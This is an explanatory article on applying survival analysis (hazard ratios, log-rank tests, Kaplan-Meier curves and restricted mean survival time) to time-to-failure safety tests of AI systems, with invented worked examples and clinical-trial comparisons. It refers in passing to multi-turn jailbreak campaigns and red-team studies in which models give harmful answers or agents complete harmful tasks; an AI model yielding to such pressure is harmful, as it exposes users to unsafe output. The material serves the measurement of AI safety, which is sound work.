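# Restricted mean survival time and hazard ratios in time-to-failure tests of AI systems

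## What does a time-to-failure test measure?

A time-to-failure test runs an AI system many times and records how long each run lasts before the system's first safety failure. A run may be one conversation, one attack campaign or one episode of an agent working on a task. It ends when the system fails or the tester stops watching, and many runs end without an observed failure. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such data, developed in medicine and industrial life testing, where some patients are still alive and some machine parts still work when the study ends.

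The hazard ratio and restricted mean survival time (RMST) are two ways to compare systems on data like these. The hazard ratio is the ratio of two systems' failure rates, while RMST is a system's average failure-free time up to a fixed limit. The choice between them matters most when the ratio of failure rates changes during a run. Most of the evidence on which to choose comes from clinical trials.

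Suppose a tester runs two chat systems 1,000 times each. In every run, a simulated user presses for something the system should refuse, for up to 20 turns, and the run stops at the first harmful answer. By the end, 319 of the first system's runs have failed and 332 of the second's, so the failure rates are nearly equal, at 32% and 33%. But 266 of the first system's failures came within five turns, compared with 96 of the second's. People who hold short conversations would meet nearly three times as many failures with the first system, a difference that the overall percentages don't show.

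Li, Krishnan and Padman argue in *Time-to-Inconsistency* (2025) that aggregate scores cannot distinguish a model that gives way at the first mild push from one that holds for many turns and then degrades. Cancer researchers met the same problem earlier. In *Survival Analysis Part I* (2003), Clark, Bradburn and colleagues discuss a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They call these figures potentially misleading because they omit how long each patient stayed in remission. The median time in remission was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments.

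Failure times can also vary widely within one system. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested language models in 20 runs each of 400 steps and recorded the step at which each run first broke any of the task's rules. For the model with 32 billion parameters, five runs failed within 25 steps and six never failed. The paper treats this as a pattern that still needs replication. The total of 14 failures in 20 runs doesn't show how much the individual runs differed.

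### Event, clock and budget

The event is whatever the test counts as a failure, and only the first one in a run matters. A system that produces harmful text at turn 3 and again at turn 7 has a failure time of 3. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety training for models that take images as well as text, scores every turn of a dialogue from −3 to 3 and counts the first turn below 2 as the failure, which is a strict threshold. A looser threshold would make some failures later and remove others. Presumably for this reason, the study repeated its comparison at several thresholds, and the trained model kept its lead.

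The start of observation needs to be defined with the same care. Li and colleagues asked models a question, challenged the answer for up to eight turns with prompts such as "Are you sure?", and timed the first wrong answer. This event is an inconsistency, which need not be a safety violation. They kept only conversations whose first answer was correct, which excluded immediate failures. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves, separately reports the rate of unsafe first answers and the rate at which conversations that began safely turn unsafe at the second or third turn. Both designs are defensible, but a system with many immediate failures would look much better under Li and colleagues' design.

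The clock is the unit in which the tester counts time to failure, which can be turns or something else. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, send the same prompt repeatedly and count the generations up to the first unsafe response. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count the strategies an automated attacker has to try before an agent completes a harmful task. They chose this clock because a plain success rate ignores the attacker's effort, which may differ a good deal between two agents with similar final rates. Each strategy can take up to ten turns, so the same campaign has one failure time in strategies and another in turns, and a comparison between two agents could in principle depend on which clock is used.

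The budget is the longest a run may last. It is eight turns for Li and colleagues, ten turns for *SaFeR-Steer*, and ten strategies for Talokar and colleagues. A run that reaches its budget without failing, or stops early because a server crashed, is censored, meaning the tester knows only that the failure time is longer than the time observed. Treating the observed time as the failure time makes the system look worse than it is. Censoring is more common when failures are rarer. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a well-aligned model with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response to some prompt. With ten generations per prompt, practically every run on such prompts is censored.

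### Survival curve and hazard

The survival curve, S(t), is the share of runs that have not failed by turn t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard, h(t), is the chance of failing at turn t given no failure so far. S(t) is calculated over all the runs that started, but h(t) only over those still going. A system can therefore have a low hazard at turn 30 simply because the runs most prone to failure had already failed long before.

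One formula ties them together. To get through t turns a run must get through each of them in order, so the chances multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 0.1 at each of three turns, S(3) is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Adding the three hazards and subtracting from 1 would give 0.7, which is too low because only runs that survived the earlier turns can fail at the second and third. *TAF-MED* reports hazards of this kind, though it doesn't use the word. It gives the chance of an unsafe second answer after a safe first one, and of an unsafe third answer after two safe ones. The same logic applies on a continuous clock such as hours, where the hazard is a rate per unit of time and S(t) is e raised to minus the accumulated hazard.

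The hazard ratio is one system's hazard divided by another's. If the ratio is 2, the first system's surviving runs are failing twice as fast as the second's. The ratio can change from one turn to the next, but Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, assumed that it stays constant in his model for comparing groups. Under this assumption, called proportional hazards, one group's hazard can change over time in any way, as long as the other group's hazard is always the same multiple of it. Cox also described how to add a term that lets the multiple change with time, partly as a way of checking the simpler model.

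Proportional hazards have a visible consequence. If one system's hazard is higher at every turn, then every factor (1 − hazard) in its product is smaller, and its survival curve lies below the other's from the first turn to the last. Two true survival curves that cross therefore cannot come from proportional hazards. (Curves that never cross may still come from hazards whose ratio changes.)

### Estimating the curve from eight runs

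*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduced the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve from real data, which contain both failures and censored runs. At each turn with a failure, the estimator divides the number of failures by the number of runs at risk (those still under observation that had not failed before that turn) to estimate the hazard. It then multiplies the factors (1 − hazard), as in the formula above.

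Suppose a tester does eight runs, each limited to 12 turns. Four fail, at turns 2, 5, 5 and 9. One has not failed when a technical fault stops it at turn 4. The other three reach turn 12 without failing.

| Turn | Runs at risk | Failures | 1 − hazard | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.4375 |

All eight runs are at risk at turn 2. One fails there and another drops out at turn 4, which leaves six at risk at turn 5. The censored run produces no step in the curve and counts in the denominator only while the tester was watching it. The curve stays level at 0.4375 from turn 9 to turn 12. Beyond turn 12 it has no defined value, and Kaplan and Meier say only that it lies between zero and the last estimate.

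When a failure and a censoring fall on the same turn, the convention is to treat the failure as happening first. If the faulty run had stopped at turn 5 instead of turn 4, it would still have been at risk when the two failures happened, and S(5) would be 0.875 × 5/7 = 0.625.

Dropping the censored runs leaves only the four failures, so the curve reaches zero at turn 9 and the system appears to fail every time, although three of its eight runs lasted the whole test. Counting the censored runs as failures when they stopped also takes the curve to zero, at turn 12, although the system had not failed in any of those four runs. Counting only the faulty run as a failure is a milder mistake, and puts survival at turn 12 at 3/8, or 0.375. Counting that run as a survivor gives 4/8, or 0.5. The Kaplan-Meier estimate falls between the two. Half of the six runs still at risk after turn 4 lasted to the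 end, so the estimate in effect counts the lost run as half a survival, which gives 3.5/8, or 0.4375.

Kaplan and Meier showed how large the error from ignoring censored items can be. In their example, 100 items are tested for two years, of which 70 fail in the first year, 15 fail in the second, and 15 survive. Another 1,000 items are tested for only one year, of which 750 fail and 250 are censored while still working. Ignoring the 250 censored items gives a two-year survival estimate of 15 out of 850, or 0.018, which they call "an absurd result". That calculation counts all the failures from the larger batch but none of its survivors. The correct calculation uses both batches for the first year, which 280 of the 1,100 items survive (0.255). Of the 30 items followed into the second year, 15 survive it, so the two-year estimate is half of 0.255, or 0.127, about seven times as high.

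The method assumes that censored runs are no more and no less likely to fail later than the runs that continue. A budget fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. For their own setting, Davidov and colleagues let the tester give some prompts more generations than others, but the tester must set the number before sampling starts and not adjust it in light of the responses. A supervisor who halts conversations that are starting to look dangerous would violate the assumption. Competing events, which are endings such as task completion after which the failure can no longer occur, raise a separate difficulty. In *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) add that subjects who enter a study early and late should have the same survival chances. In an AI test, a provider that updates the model halfway through would violate this requirement.

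### Two invented systems

Of the two chat systems from the plain case, System A has a hazard of 0.06 at each of turns 1 to 5 and 0.005 at every later turn, while System B has a hazard of 0.02 at every turn. Both systems are invented, so the product formula gives their true survival curves without estimation. For example, System A's survival probability at turn 20 is S(20) = 0.94^5 × 0.995^15.

| | S(5) | S(20) | S(50) |
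|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.734 | 0.681 | 0.586 |
| System B | 0.904 | 0.668 | 0.364 |

B is far ahead at turn 5. The curves cross near turn 19, which is why the 20-turn test found almost equal failure percentages. By turn 50, well over half of A's runs survive, compared with just over a third of B's. The hazard ratio of A to B is 3 for the first five turns and 0.25 from then on. This is a rather extreme case of non-proportional hazards, because the ratio goes from above 1 to below 1. A system with a hazard of 0.03 for the first five turns and 0.0025 afterwards would be proportional to A, because its hazard would be half of A's at every turn, even though neither system's hazard is constant.

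For System B, a single failure percentage is enough to determine the whole curve. If the hazard is constant, 33% failures in 20 turns implies a hazard of about 0.02 per turn. Davidov and colleagues make the equivalent point about independent responses to one prompt, where the waiting time and the failure probability carry the same information. For System A, many different curves are consistent with the percentage at turn 20.

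Real tests show similar patterns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that successful attacks worked within the first one or two steps, so failures were concentrated even earlier than in A. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents from eight model families 20 chances each to abandon a commitment to wait for a larger reward. Breaking this commitment isn't a safety violation, but the study's 84,540 runs make the timing of failures easy to see. About 18% of runs failed, and roughly a third of those failures came at the first step. The models differed in the shape of their hazard as well as its level. Some had a nearly flat hazard, as B does, some had an early spike, and others became vulnerable again late in the run.

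System B is safer for an operator whose users rarely go past ten turns, and system A is safer for one who leaves agents working for fifty. Anyone publishing a single comparison for both operators must first decide how much weight to give early failures relative to late ones.

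## What does a hazard ratio mean when hazards are not proportional?

Medical researchers usually compare two groups with one hazard ratio, estimated with Cox's model, and one p-value, from the log-rank test. Both calculations count the failures in each group at each turn.

### The log-rank test

Nathan Mantel proposed the log-rank test in 1966. It calculates how many failures each system would be expected to have if both had the same hazard at every turn. Suppose a tester makes 200 runs each of Systems A and B, the invented systems from the previous section. A's hazard is 0.06 for the first five turns and 0.005 afterwards, and B's is always 0.02. On average, 12 of A's runs and 4 of B's fail at turn 1. With equal hazards, these 16 failures would split in proportion to the runs at risk. Each system has 200 runs at risk, so A's expected share is 8 failures, 4 fewer than the 12 it has.

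At turn 2, 188 of A's runs and 196 of B's are still at risk, and 15.2 fail on average. A's expected share is 15.2 × 188/384 = 7.44, but 11.28 of the failures are A's, an excess of 3.84. The test adds up these differences over all the turns with a failure and divides the total by its standard deviation. If n_A and n_B are the runs at risk at some turn, n is their sum, and d_A of the d failures are A's, then:

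difference = d_A − d × n_A / n

variance = n_A × n_B × d × (n − d) / (n² × (n − 1))

z = (sum of the differences) / √(sum of the variances)

The variance at turn 1, for instance, is 200 × 200 × 16 × 384 / (400² × 399) = 3.85. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. A positive z means A fails more than it would if the hazards were equal.

| Budget | A's failures | Expected if hazards were equal | Difference | Standard deviation | z |
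|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 53.2 | 34.8 | +18.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 20 turns | 63.9 | 62.2 | +1.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 turns | 82.9 | 106.4 | −23.5 | 7.2 | −3.3 |

These are average counts, and the z from any real test would scatter around the value in the table by about 1.

If the two systems have equal hazards throughout, the test gives a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should. Every run at risk is then equally likely to be among those that fail, whichever system it belongs to. The differences therefore average zero, and their variance can be worked out by counting, like that of the number of red cards in a hand dealt from a known deck. The hazard can rise, fall or spike, as long as it does the same in both systems. Non-proportional hazards can't change this false positive rate, because two equal hazards always have a ratio of 1 and so are proportional.

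The log-rank test gives the difference at each turn the same weight, which is the best choice for detecting a real difference when the hazard ratio is the same at every turn. If the ratio changes, some turns add mostly noise, and others can cancel earlier differences. Jiménez (2019), in *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards*, simulated a cancer trial in which 258 events gave the test a 90% chance of detecting a drug's benefit. When the drug took two months to start working, the chance fell to 67%, and he calculated that the trial would have needed 82% more patients to make up for it. Weighted log-rank tests, which count early or late failures more heavily, can recover some of this loss if the researcher correctly guesses how the ratio changes.

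For A and B, the early and late differences almost cancel by turn 20, because A has 18.4 more failures than expected in the first five turns and 16.8 fewer in the next fifteen. A tester who ran to turn 20 would need roughly 9,000 runs per system for a typical z to reach 1.96, while one who stopped at turn 5 would have had a clear result with 200 runs per system. *The Role of Occlusion* (2022), a paper on cancer trials, makes the general point that under non-proportional hazards the power of the log-rank test does not necessarily keep increasing as a study goes on.

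### How the Cox model arrives at one ratio

When hazards are proportional, a single hazard ratio holds for every turn. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) points out that people often read it as a ratio of failure percentages, which it isn't, even when hazards are proportional. For example, a system with a constant hazard of 0.04 per turn fails in 87% of 50-turn runs, and one with a hazard of 0.02 fails in 64%. The hazard ratio is 2, but the ratio of failure percentages is about 1.4.

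To estimate the ratio, call it θ, the Cox model uses only the order of the failures and the runs at risk at each one. If A's hazard is θ times B's, then the chance that a given failure came from A is:

θ × n_A / (θ × n_A + n_B)

The hazards cancel out of this formula, so the tester doesn't need to know their shape. Adding up these chances over all the failures gives a predicted number of failures for A. The fitted θ is the value that makes this prediction equal the actual number. With θ = 1, the prediction is the "expected" column in the table above, so the log-rank test in effect checks whether a ratio of 1 fits the data.

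With a budget of five turns, θ = 3 fits perfectly. At turn 1 it predicts that 600/800 of the 16 failures will be A's, which is the actual 12, and it does equally well at the other four turns. With a longer budget no single value fits every turn, and the fitted ratio becomes a compromise between 3 and 0.25. Because B's hazard is constant, the equation for θ simplifies to a weighted average of these two ratios, in which each turn has the weight n_A × n_B / (θ × n_A + n_B). With a 20-turn budget, turns 1 to 5 have 29.2% of the total weight. With a 50-turn budget they have 13.9%. The fitted ratios are:

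20 turns: 0.292 × 3 + 0.708 × 0.25 = 1.05

50 turns: 0.139 × 3 + 0.861 × 0.25 = 0.63

So three testers could study the same two systems correctly, and one could report that A's hazard is three times B's, another that the two are about equal, and the third that A's is more than a third lower. The actual hazard ratio is not close to 1.05 at any turn. The log-rank results agree with the reported ratios, since z ≈ ln(θ) × √d/2, where d is the total number of failures. At 50 turns d is 210, so z is about −0.46 × 14.5/2 = −3.3.

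θ appears in its own weights, so software has to find it by repeated approximation. Struthers and Kalbfleisch worked out in 1986 what this procedure estimates when hazards are not proportional. As the sample grows, the estimate settles on a definite value, but only an equation of this kind defines it. Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators*, describe that value as a ratio of weighted hazards whose weights depend on the answer, and count it as a failure of simplicity. It is hard to see how a safety team could explain it to anyone who has to act on it.

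The weights also depend on censoring. Suppose that in the 50-turn test, a technical fault unrelated to safety cuts off 5% of the remaining conversations after every turn. This makes the Kaplan-Meier curves noisier but does not bias them. However, it moves the fitted hazard ratio from 0.63 to 1.09, because fewer runs reach the later turns, where A does better. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2022) describes the same effect in general, with even uninformative censoring pulling the estimate towards the hazard ratio at short times. *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints* (Rufibach, 2017) concludes that the quantity a Cox model estimates may vary from one trial to the next, and that the log-rank test has the same defect.

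A single hazard ratio can hide large differences between phases of a trial. *Intention-to-Treat Comparisons in Randomized Trials* (Prentice and Aragaki, 2022) reports results from the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials of hormone therapy after the menopause. In the trial of estrogen with progestin, 87 women on hormones and 41 on placebo had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) during the treatment phase. The hazard ratio was 1.98 in that phase and 0.89 in the follow-up after treatment ended. A single Cox hazard ratio over both phases is 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.35), which looks like little or no effect.

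Prentice and Aragaki nevertheless defend the single ratio as a description. When they estimated a ratio for each phase and averaged the logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise estimate, they got 1.10, which is close to the single ratio. The agreement was just as close for their other outcomes. They accept that the weights may depend on censoring, but consider this unimportant in their trials, where most censoring came from the planned end of follow-up. That seems fair for a reader of one trial, but it is less help to someone comparing two AI tests with budgets of 20 and 50 turns, because the planned budget alone can move the ratio between A and B from 1.05 to 0.63.

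### Comparing only the survivors

Hernán argued in his 2010 commentary *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* that the obvious remedy, reporting a separate ratio for each period, has its own problem. His example was coronary heart disease in the same hormone trial, which had 16,608 participants. The hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year, between 1.25 and 1.45 in years two to five, and 0.70 from the sixth year on. Read literally, these ratios would mean that the hormones harm the heart at first and later protect it.

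Hernán's alternative explanation is that women differ in how susceptible they are to heart disease. If hormones raise the risk, the most susceptible women in the hormone group fall ill sooner than their counterparts on placebo. By year six, the women still at risk in the hormone group are less susceptible on average than those still at risk in the placebo group, and the hazard ratio for that year compares only these remaining women. Randomisation made the groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable once the treatment affects who remains at risk. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, agree that the survivors are typically not comparable, even in a randomised trial.

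The same thing can happen in an AI test. Suppose two more invented systems, C and D, are run on the same scenarios, half of them easy for an attacker and half hard. C's hazard is 0.2 on the easy scenarios and 0.01 on the hard ones, while D's is 0.4 and 0.02. D's hazard is therefore exactly twice C's on every scenario at every turn.

| Turn | Easy scenarios among C's runs at risk | Easy scenarios among D's runs at risk | Hazard ratio, D to C |
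|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 6 | 26% | 8% | 0.85 |
| 9 | 15% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2% | under 0.1% | 1.51 |

By turn 9, D has failed on almost all the easy scenarios, so nearly all its remaining runs are on hard ones. C still has a fair number of runs going on easy scenarios. A tester who looked only at the runs still going at turn 9 would conclude that D is safer. By turn 20, C has failed on most of its easy scenarios too, and the ratio rises back towards 2.

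The survival curves avoid this problem because they cover all the runs that started. This is the main reason Dumas and Stensrud prefer survival comparisons to hazard ratios. D's curve is below C's throughout, and at turn 20 survival is 33% for D and 41% for C.

Selection also makes the fitted ratio differ from the effect on individuals. In a numerical example in *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors* (2024), a treatment cuts every individual's hazard to a third, but individuals differ in their underlying risk. The Cox estimate is 0.49, or 0.45 with some random censoring. *Recovering the Target Hazard Ratio Under Nonproportional Hazards* (2026) reviews several corrections, but the simple formulas among them require knowing how much risk varies between individuals.

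### Replies in defence of the hazard ratio

Ying and Xu (2023) reply in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* that whether a changing hazard ratio is causal depends on the definition of a causal effect. Donald Rubin's definition requires comparing outcomes in the same set of individuals, which a hazard ratio does not do because the two groups have different survivors. James Robins's definition allows a comparison of any property of two outcome distributions, one with everybody treated and one with nobody treated. A ratio of hazards meets this definition because a hazard is a property of a distribution. A constant hazard ratio is simpler to justify as causal because it equals the ratio of the logarithms of the two survival probabilities, which cover everyone who started.

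This seems right. The ratio of 0.70 at turn 9 is a consequence of having run D instead of C, but it doesn't mean that switching a given conversation from C to D at that point would make it safer, which is how an operator would probably read it. Ying and Xu advise looking at the whole curve of hazard ratios over time, never at one late point in isolation. They also suggest checking the survival curves. If a treatment only removes the most vulnerable people early and helps nobody, its survival curve stays below the other. The curves of A and B cross, so A's later advantage can't be entirely due to selection.

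Another reply is that selection does bias the hazard ratio, but usually only slightly. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials in which a hidden trait raised some participants' hazard. When the trait multiplied the hazard by five or less, the bias in the overall log hazard ratio stayed below 20%. The bias was also modest when the trait was rare or few participants had the event.

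They then simulated trials based on Hernán's example, with a constant true ratio of 1.81 and the same number of heart disease cases as the real trial. Even with a trait that multiplied the hazard by 25, only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as the published 1.24, and none gave a final-period ratio as low as 0.70. With a very skewed trait that had an extreme effect, about a tenth of the simulated trials gave an overall ratio of 1.24 or lower. Abrahamowicz and colleagues think other causes are more likely, including the fact that 42% of women in the hormone group stopped taking the treatment. They add that the confidence interval for the 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so the apparent protection may have been due to chance.

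This answers Hernán's example well, and it means that anyone who blames selection should estimate its size. But it carries over to AI tests only if scenarios differ no more than patients do. Abrahamowicz and colleagues say that epidemiologists almost never find a factor that multiplies the hazard by 15. The easy scenarios for C and D multiply it by 20, and that may not be extreme for prompts, some of which break a model at once while others have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Unlike doctors, AI testers can run the same scenario many times on both systems and compare hazards within it, which would show directly how much of a changing ratio comes from selection.

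### Testing whether hazards are proportional

Researchers often check for proportional hazards before they report a hazard ratio, usually with Schoenfeld residuals. In a comparison of A and B, each failure's residual is 1 if the failing run was A's or 0 if it was B's, minus the fitted model's probability that the run would be A's. If the hazards are proportional, the residuals average about zero at each turn, so the check looks for a trend in them over time.

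With a 20-turn budget and the fitted ratio of 1.05, the model gives a 51% chance that a failure at turn 1 is A's. A's actual share of failures at that turn is 75%, so the average residual is +0.24. At turn 6 the model gives 46% and the actual share is 17%, so the average residual is −0.29. The fitting procedure makes the residuals sum to zero across all failures, but a plot would clearly show the drop after turn 5. With 200 runs per system, the test would almost certainly detect it.

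With 20 runs per system, as many as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* made for each model, a test would probably miss this twelvefold change in the hazard ratio. On average, A would have 5.3 failures in the first five turns and 1.1 in the next fifteen, while B would have 1.9 and then 4.7. Even a tester who knew to split the data at turn 5 would typically get a z of only about 1.8 for the difference between the two periods.

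More runs don't help if the budget ends before the hazard ratio changes. The ratio of A to B is exactly 3 for the first five turns, so a test on a five-turn budget has no change to detect. Prentice and Aragaki's data include a real example, although they tested for a trend by adding a time-dependent term to the Cox model instead of using residuals. In the trial of estrogen alone, the hazard ratio for stroke showed no sign of changing during the treatment phase (p = 0.45), but it was 1.39 over that phase and 0.89 afterwards (p = 0.003 for the difference). A test for a steady trend can also miss a ratio that falls and then recovers, as the ratio for C and D does.

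Hernán and Stensrud go further and argue that testing for proportional hazards is pointless and should stop. The underlying reason, according to Dumas and Stensrud, is that the assumption is implausible whenever individuals differ in their susceptibility, even if the treatment has the same effect on all of them. On this view, failing to reject proportional hazards mostly means that the sample was small, and a test on a very large sample will reject them even when the departure is too slight to matter.

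Some researchers still use a test of proportional hazards to choose which summary to report. The machine-learning paper *From Persistence to Survival* (Murris, Stolz and Borgwardt, 2026), which applies survival methods to the shape of data, reports a hazard ratio if the residuals look acceptable and a difference in medians if they don't. In a small AI test, this rule would tend to select the hazard ratio because there was too little data to reject proportionality. Rufibach raises the possibility of using a valid test to decide whether the groups differ, and then a summary with a clearer meaning to express by how much. But a tester who used the log-rank test to compare A and B on a 20-turn budget would usually find no difference to summarise.

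## What is restricted mean survival time?

Restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average number of turns a run lasts before it fails, where any run that gets past a fixed time limit, τ, counts as τ turns. If T is the turn of the first failure, then:

RMST(τ) = E[min(T, τ)]

With a limit of 20 turns, a run that fails at turn 6 contributes 6 to the average, and a run that would have failed at turn 300 contributes 20. Restricted mean survival time (RMST) describes a single system and is measured in turns, whereas a hazard ratio has no unit and is defined only for a pair of systems. A tester compares two systems by subtracting one RMST from the other.

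RMST is also the area under the survival curve up to τ. A run that fails at turn 6 has not yet failed at turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which makes six turns. So min(T, τ) is the number of turns from 0 to τ − 1 at which the run has not yet failed, and its average over all runs is:

RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1)

Each term in the sum is the area of a bar one turn wide. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses this form for data recorded at separate visits. When time is continuous, the sum becomes the integral of S(t) from 0 to τ.

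In the earlier example of eight runs, the Kaplan-Meier curve is at 1 for turns 0 and 1, 0.875 for turns 2 to 4, 0.583 for turns 5 to 8, and 0.4375 for turns 9 to 11. This gives:

RMST(12) = 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.875 + 4 × 0.583 + 3 × 0.4375 = 8.27 turns

Filling in an estimated length for the run that a technical fault stopped at turn 4 gives the same answer. The other seven runs lasted 57 turns in total, with a limit of 12 turns per run. Six of them were still going after turn 4 and lasted 9.17 turns on average. Using that average for the interrupted run brings the total to 66.17 turns, or 8.27 turns per run across all eight.

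Restricted mean time lost (RMTL) is τ minus RMST, or 12 − 8.27 = 3.73 turns here. It is the area above the survival curve, or the sum of the failure probabilities 1 − S(t) over the same turns. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) writes RMST as the time limit minus a sum of failure probabilities.

### Counting the failing turn

When time is measured in whole turns, authors differ on whether to count the turn at which a run fails. The definition above counts it, so a run that fails at turn 5 contributes 5. If S(t) is summed from 1 to τ instead, the same run contributes 4, the number of turns it completed safely. *Dynamic Survival Transformers for Causal Inference with Electronic Health Records* (2022) starts the sum from 1 when it defines expected survival time.

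The two versions differ by 1 − S(τ), the share of runs that fail by the limit. At turn 20 this share is almost the same for Systems A and B, so the gap between their restricted means is 1.55 turns in one version and 1.54 in the other. By turn 50 many more of B's runs than of A's have failed, and the gap is 2.28 or 2.51 turns, depending on the version.

Under the usual definition, a run that fails exactly at turn τ counts the same as one that never fails, which is a small defect in short tests. Talokar and colleagues avoid this with a measure they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery, which adds up the share of attacks that have succeeded by the first strategy, by the second, and so on to the tenth. An agent jailbroken by the first strategy scores 10, one jailbroken by the tenth scores 1, and one that is never jailbroken scores 0. This is RMTL with the failing attempt counted as lost,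 whereas the usual definition would give scores of 9, 0 and 0.

Papers don't always state which count they use. Bogdanov and colleagues report an RMST of 16.47 steps for AI agents in 20-step episodes, with 82.4% of runs never failing. Those runs alone should contribute 0.824 × 20 = 16.48, which leaves nothing for the runs that failed. The steps are probably numbered from 0 to 19, with a run that never fails counted as 19. The successful runs then contribute 15.66, and the others failed at step 4.6 on average, which is plausible. If this numbering is right, the definition above would give an RMST of 17.47.

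### Why the average needs a limit

If every run continued until it failed, a tester could compare the plain averages of T. Royston and Parmar (2011), in *Survival analysis*, say that trial researchers would almost certainly prefer to work with times this way if there were no censoring. But a test with a budget usually can't measure the full average. The full average is 50 turns for System B and 151 for System A, so in a 20-turn test, both depend mostly on turns that nobody observed.

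The curve from the eight runs also ends at turn 12 without reaching zero. If some runs would never fail, the full mean is infinite. *Independent Increments and Group Sequential Tests* states that the full mean usually can't be estimated unless every event must happen within the longest follow-up.

Researchers were using limited averages before the Kaplan-Meier curve existed. Irwin worked out the uncertainty of an "expectation of life limited to n years" in *The Standard Error of an Estimate of Expectation of Life* (1949). His example used experiments in which researchers painted mice with tar and recorded when tumours appeared. Some mice died without a tumour, which is a form of censoring, and Irwin wanted to estimate the average time a mouse would have stayed free of tumours if none had died. In one experiment, 41 mice were at risk when the first tumours appeared. With a limit of 25 weeks,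 the estimated average was 15.4 weeks, with a standard error of 0.6.

In 1958, Kaplan and Meier discussed the area under their curve up to a time limit. In 1987, Karrison published a method for comparing two groups' restricted means while adjusting for patients' characteristics. Karrison intended it for cases where researchers don't expect proportional hazards. Zucker simplified the method in 1998 in *Restricted mean life with covariates*.

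Wider interest in RMST came after some prominent cancer trials turned out to have clearly non-proportional hazards. Royston and Parmar responded with *The use of restricted mean survival time to estimate the treatment effect* (2011). In *Restricted mean survival time* (2013), they showed how to plan a whole trial around RMST and concluded that the hazard ratio "cannot be recommended as a general measure" of a treatment's effect. Uno and colleagues reviewed several alternatives to the hazard ratio in 2014 and, according to Karrison and Kocherginsky's *Restricted mean survival time* (2018), concluded that the difference or ratio of two RMSTs is a good summary.

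### Standard errors

The standard error of an RMST comes from the same counts as the Kaplan-Meier curve. Suppose d of the Y runs at risk fail at some turn, and A is the area under the curve from that turn to τ. Zhao and Zhang, in *Restricted mean survival time (RMST)*, give the variance as a sum over all the turns with a failure:

variance = sum of d × A² / (Y × (Y − d))

Early failures tend to have a large A, because the estimated hazard at an early turn affects the whole curve after it. Late failures have a small A but often a small Y as well. For the eight runs:

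| Turn | d | Y | A | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 3.65 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 1.31 | 0.14 |

The total is 1.95, so the standard error is 1.40 turns. The 95% confidence interval is 8.27 ± 1.96 × 1.40, or 5.5 to 11.0 turns. On a scale that ends at 12, an interval this wide gives very little information about a system.

Many AI tests don't need this formula. If a run reaches τ without failing, its T is censored, but its min(T, τ) is known to be τ. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) treats anyone observed up to τ as a complete observation. If every run continues until it fails or reaches τ, RMST is the average of min(T, τ), and Royston and Parmar give its standard error as the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of runs. A tester can calculate both in a spreadsheet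 and compare two systems with an ordinary t-test.

### Comparing Systems A and B

For two systems tested on separate runs, the variance of the difference in RMST is the sum of the two variances. The figures below assume 200 runs of each system, each followed until it fails or reaches the time limit. The RMSTs are the true values, so estimates from a real test would vary around them.

| | τ = 20 | τ = 50 |
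|---|---|---|
| RMST of A | 15.07 | 34.07 |
| RMST of B | 16.62 | 31.79 |
| Difference, A minus B | −1.55 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation of min(T, τ) for A | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| Standard deviation of min(T, τ) for B | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.88 to −0.22 | −1.5 to 6.1 |

Over the first 20 turns, A's runs last about one and a half turns less than B's on average. An operator with 1,000 conversations of up to 20 turns could therefore expect about 1,550 more turns before failure in total from B than from A. This gain would be uneven across conversations. About two thirds of each system's runs reach turn 20 without failing, and nearly all of the gap comes from the rest, which fail after 4.5 turns on average with A and 9.8 with B.

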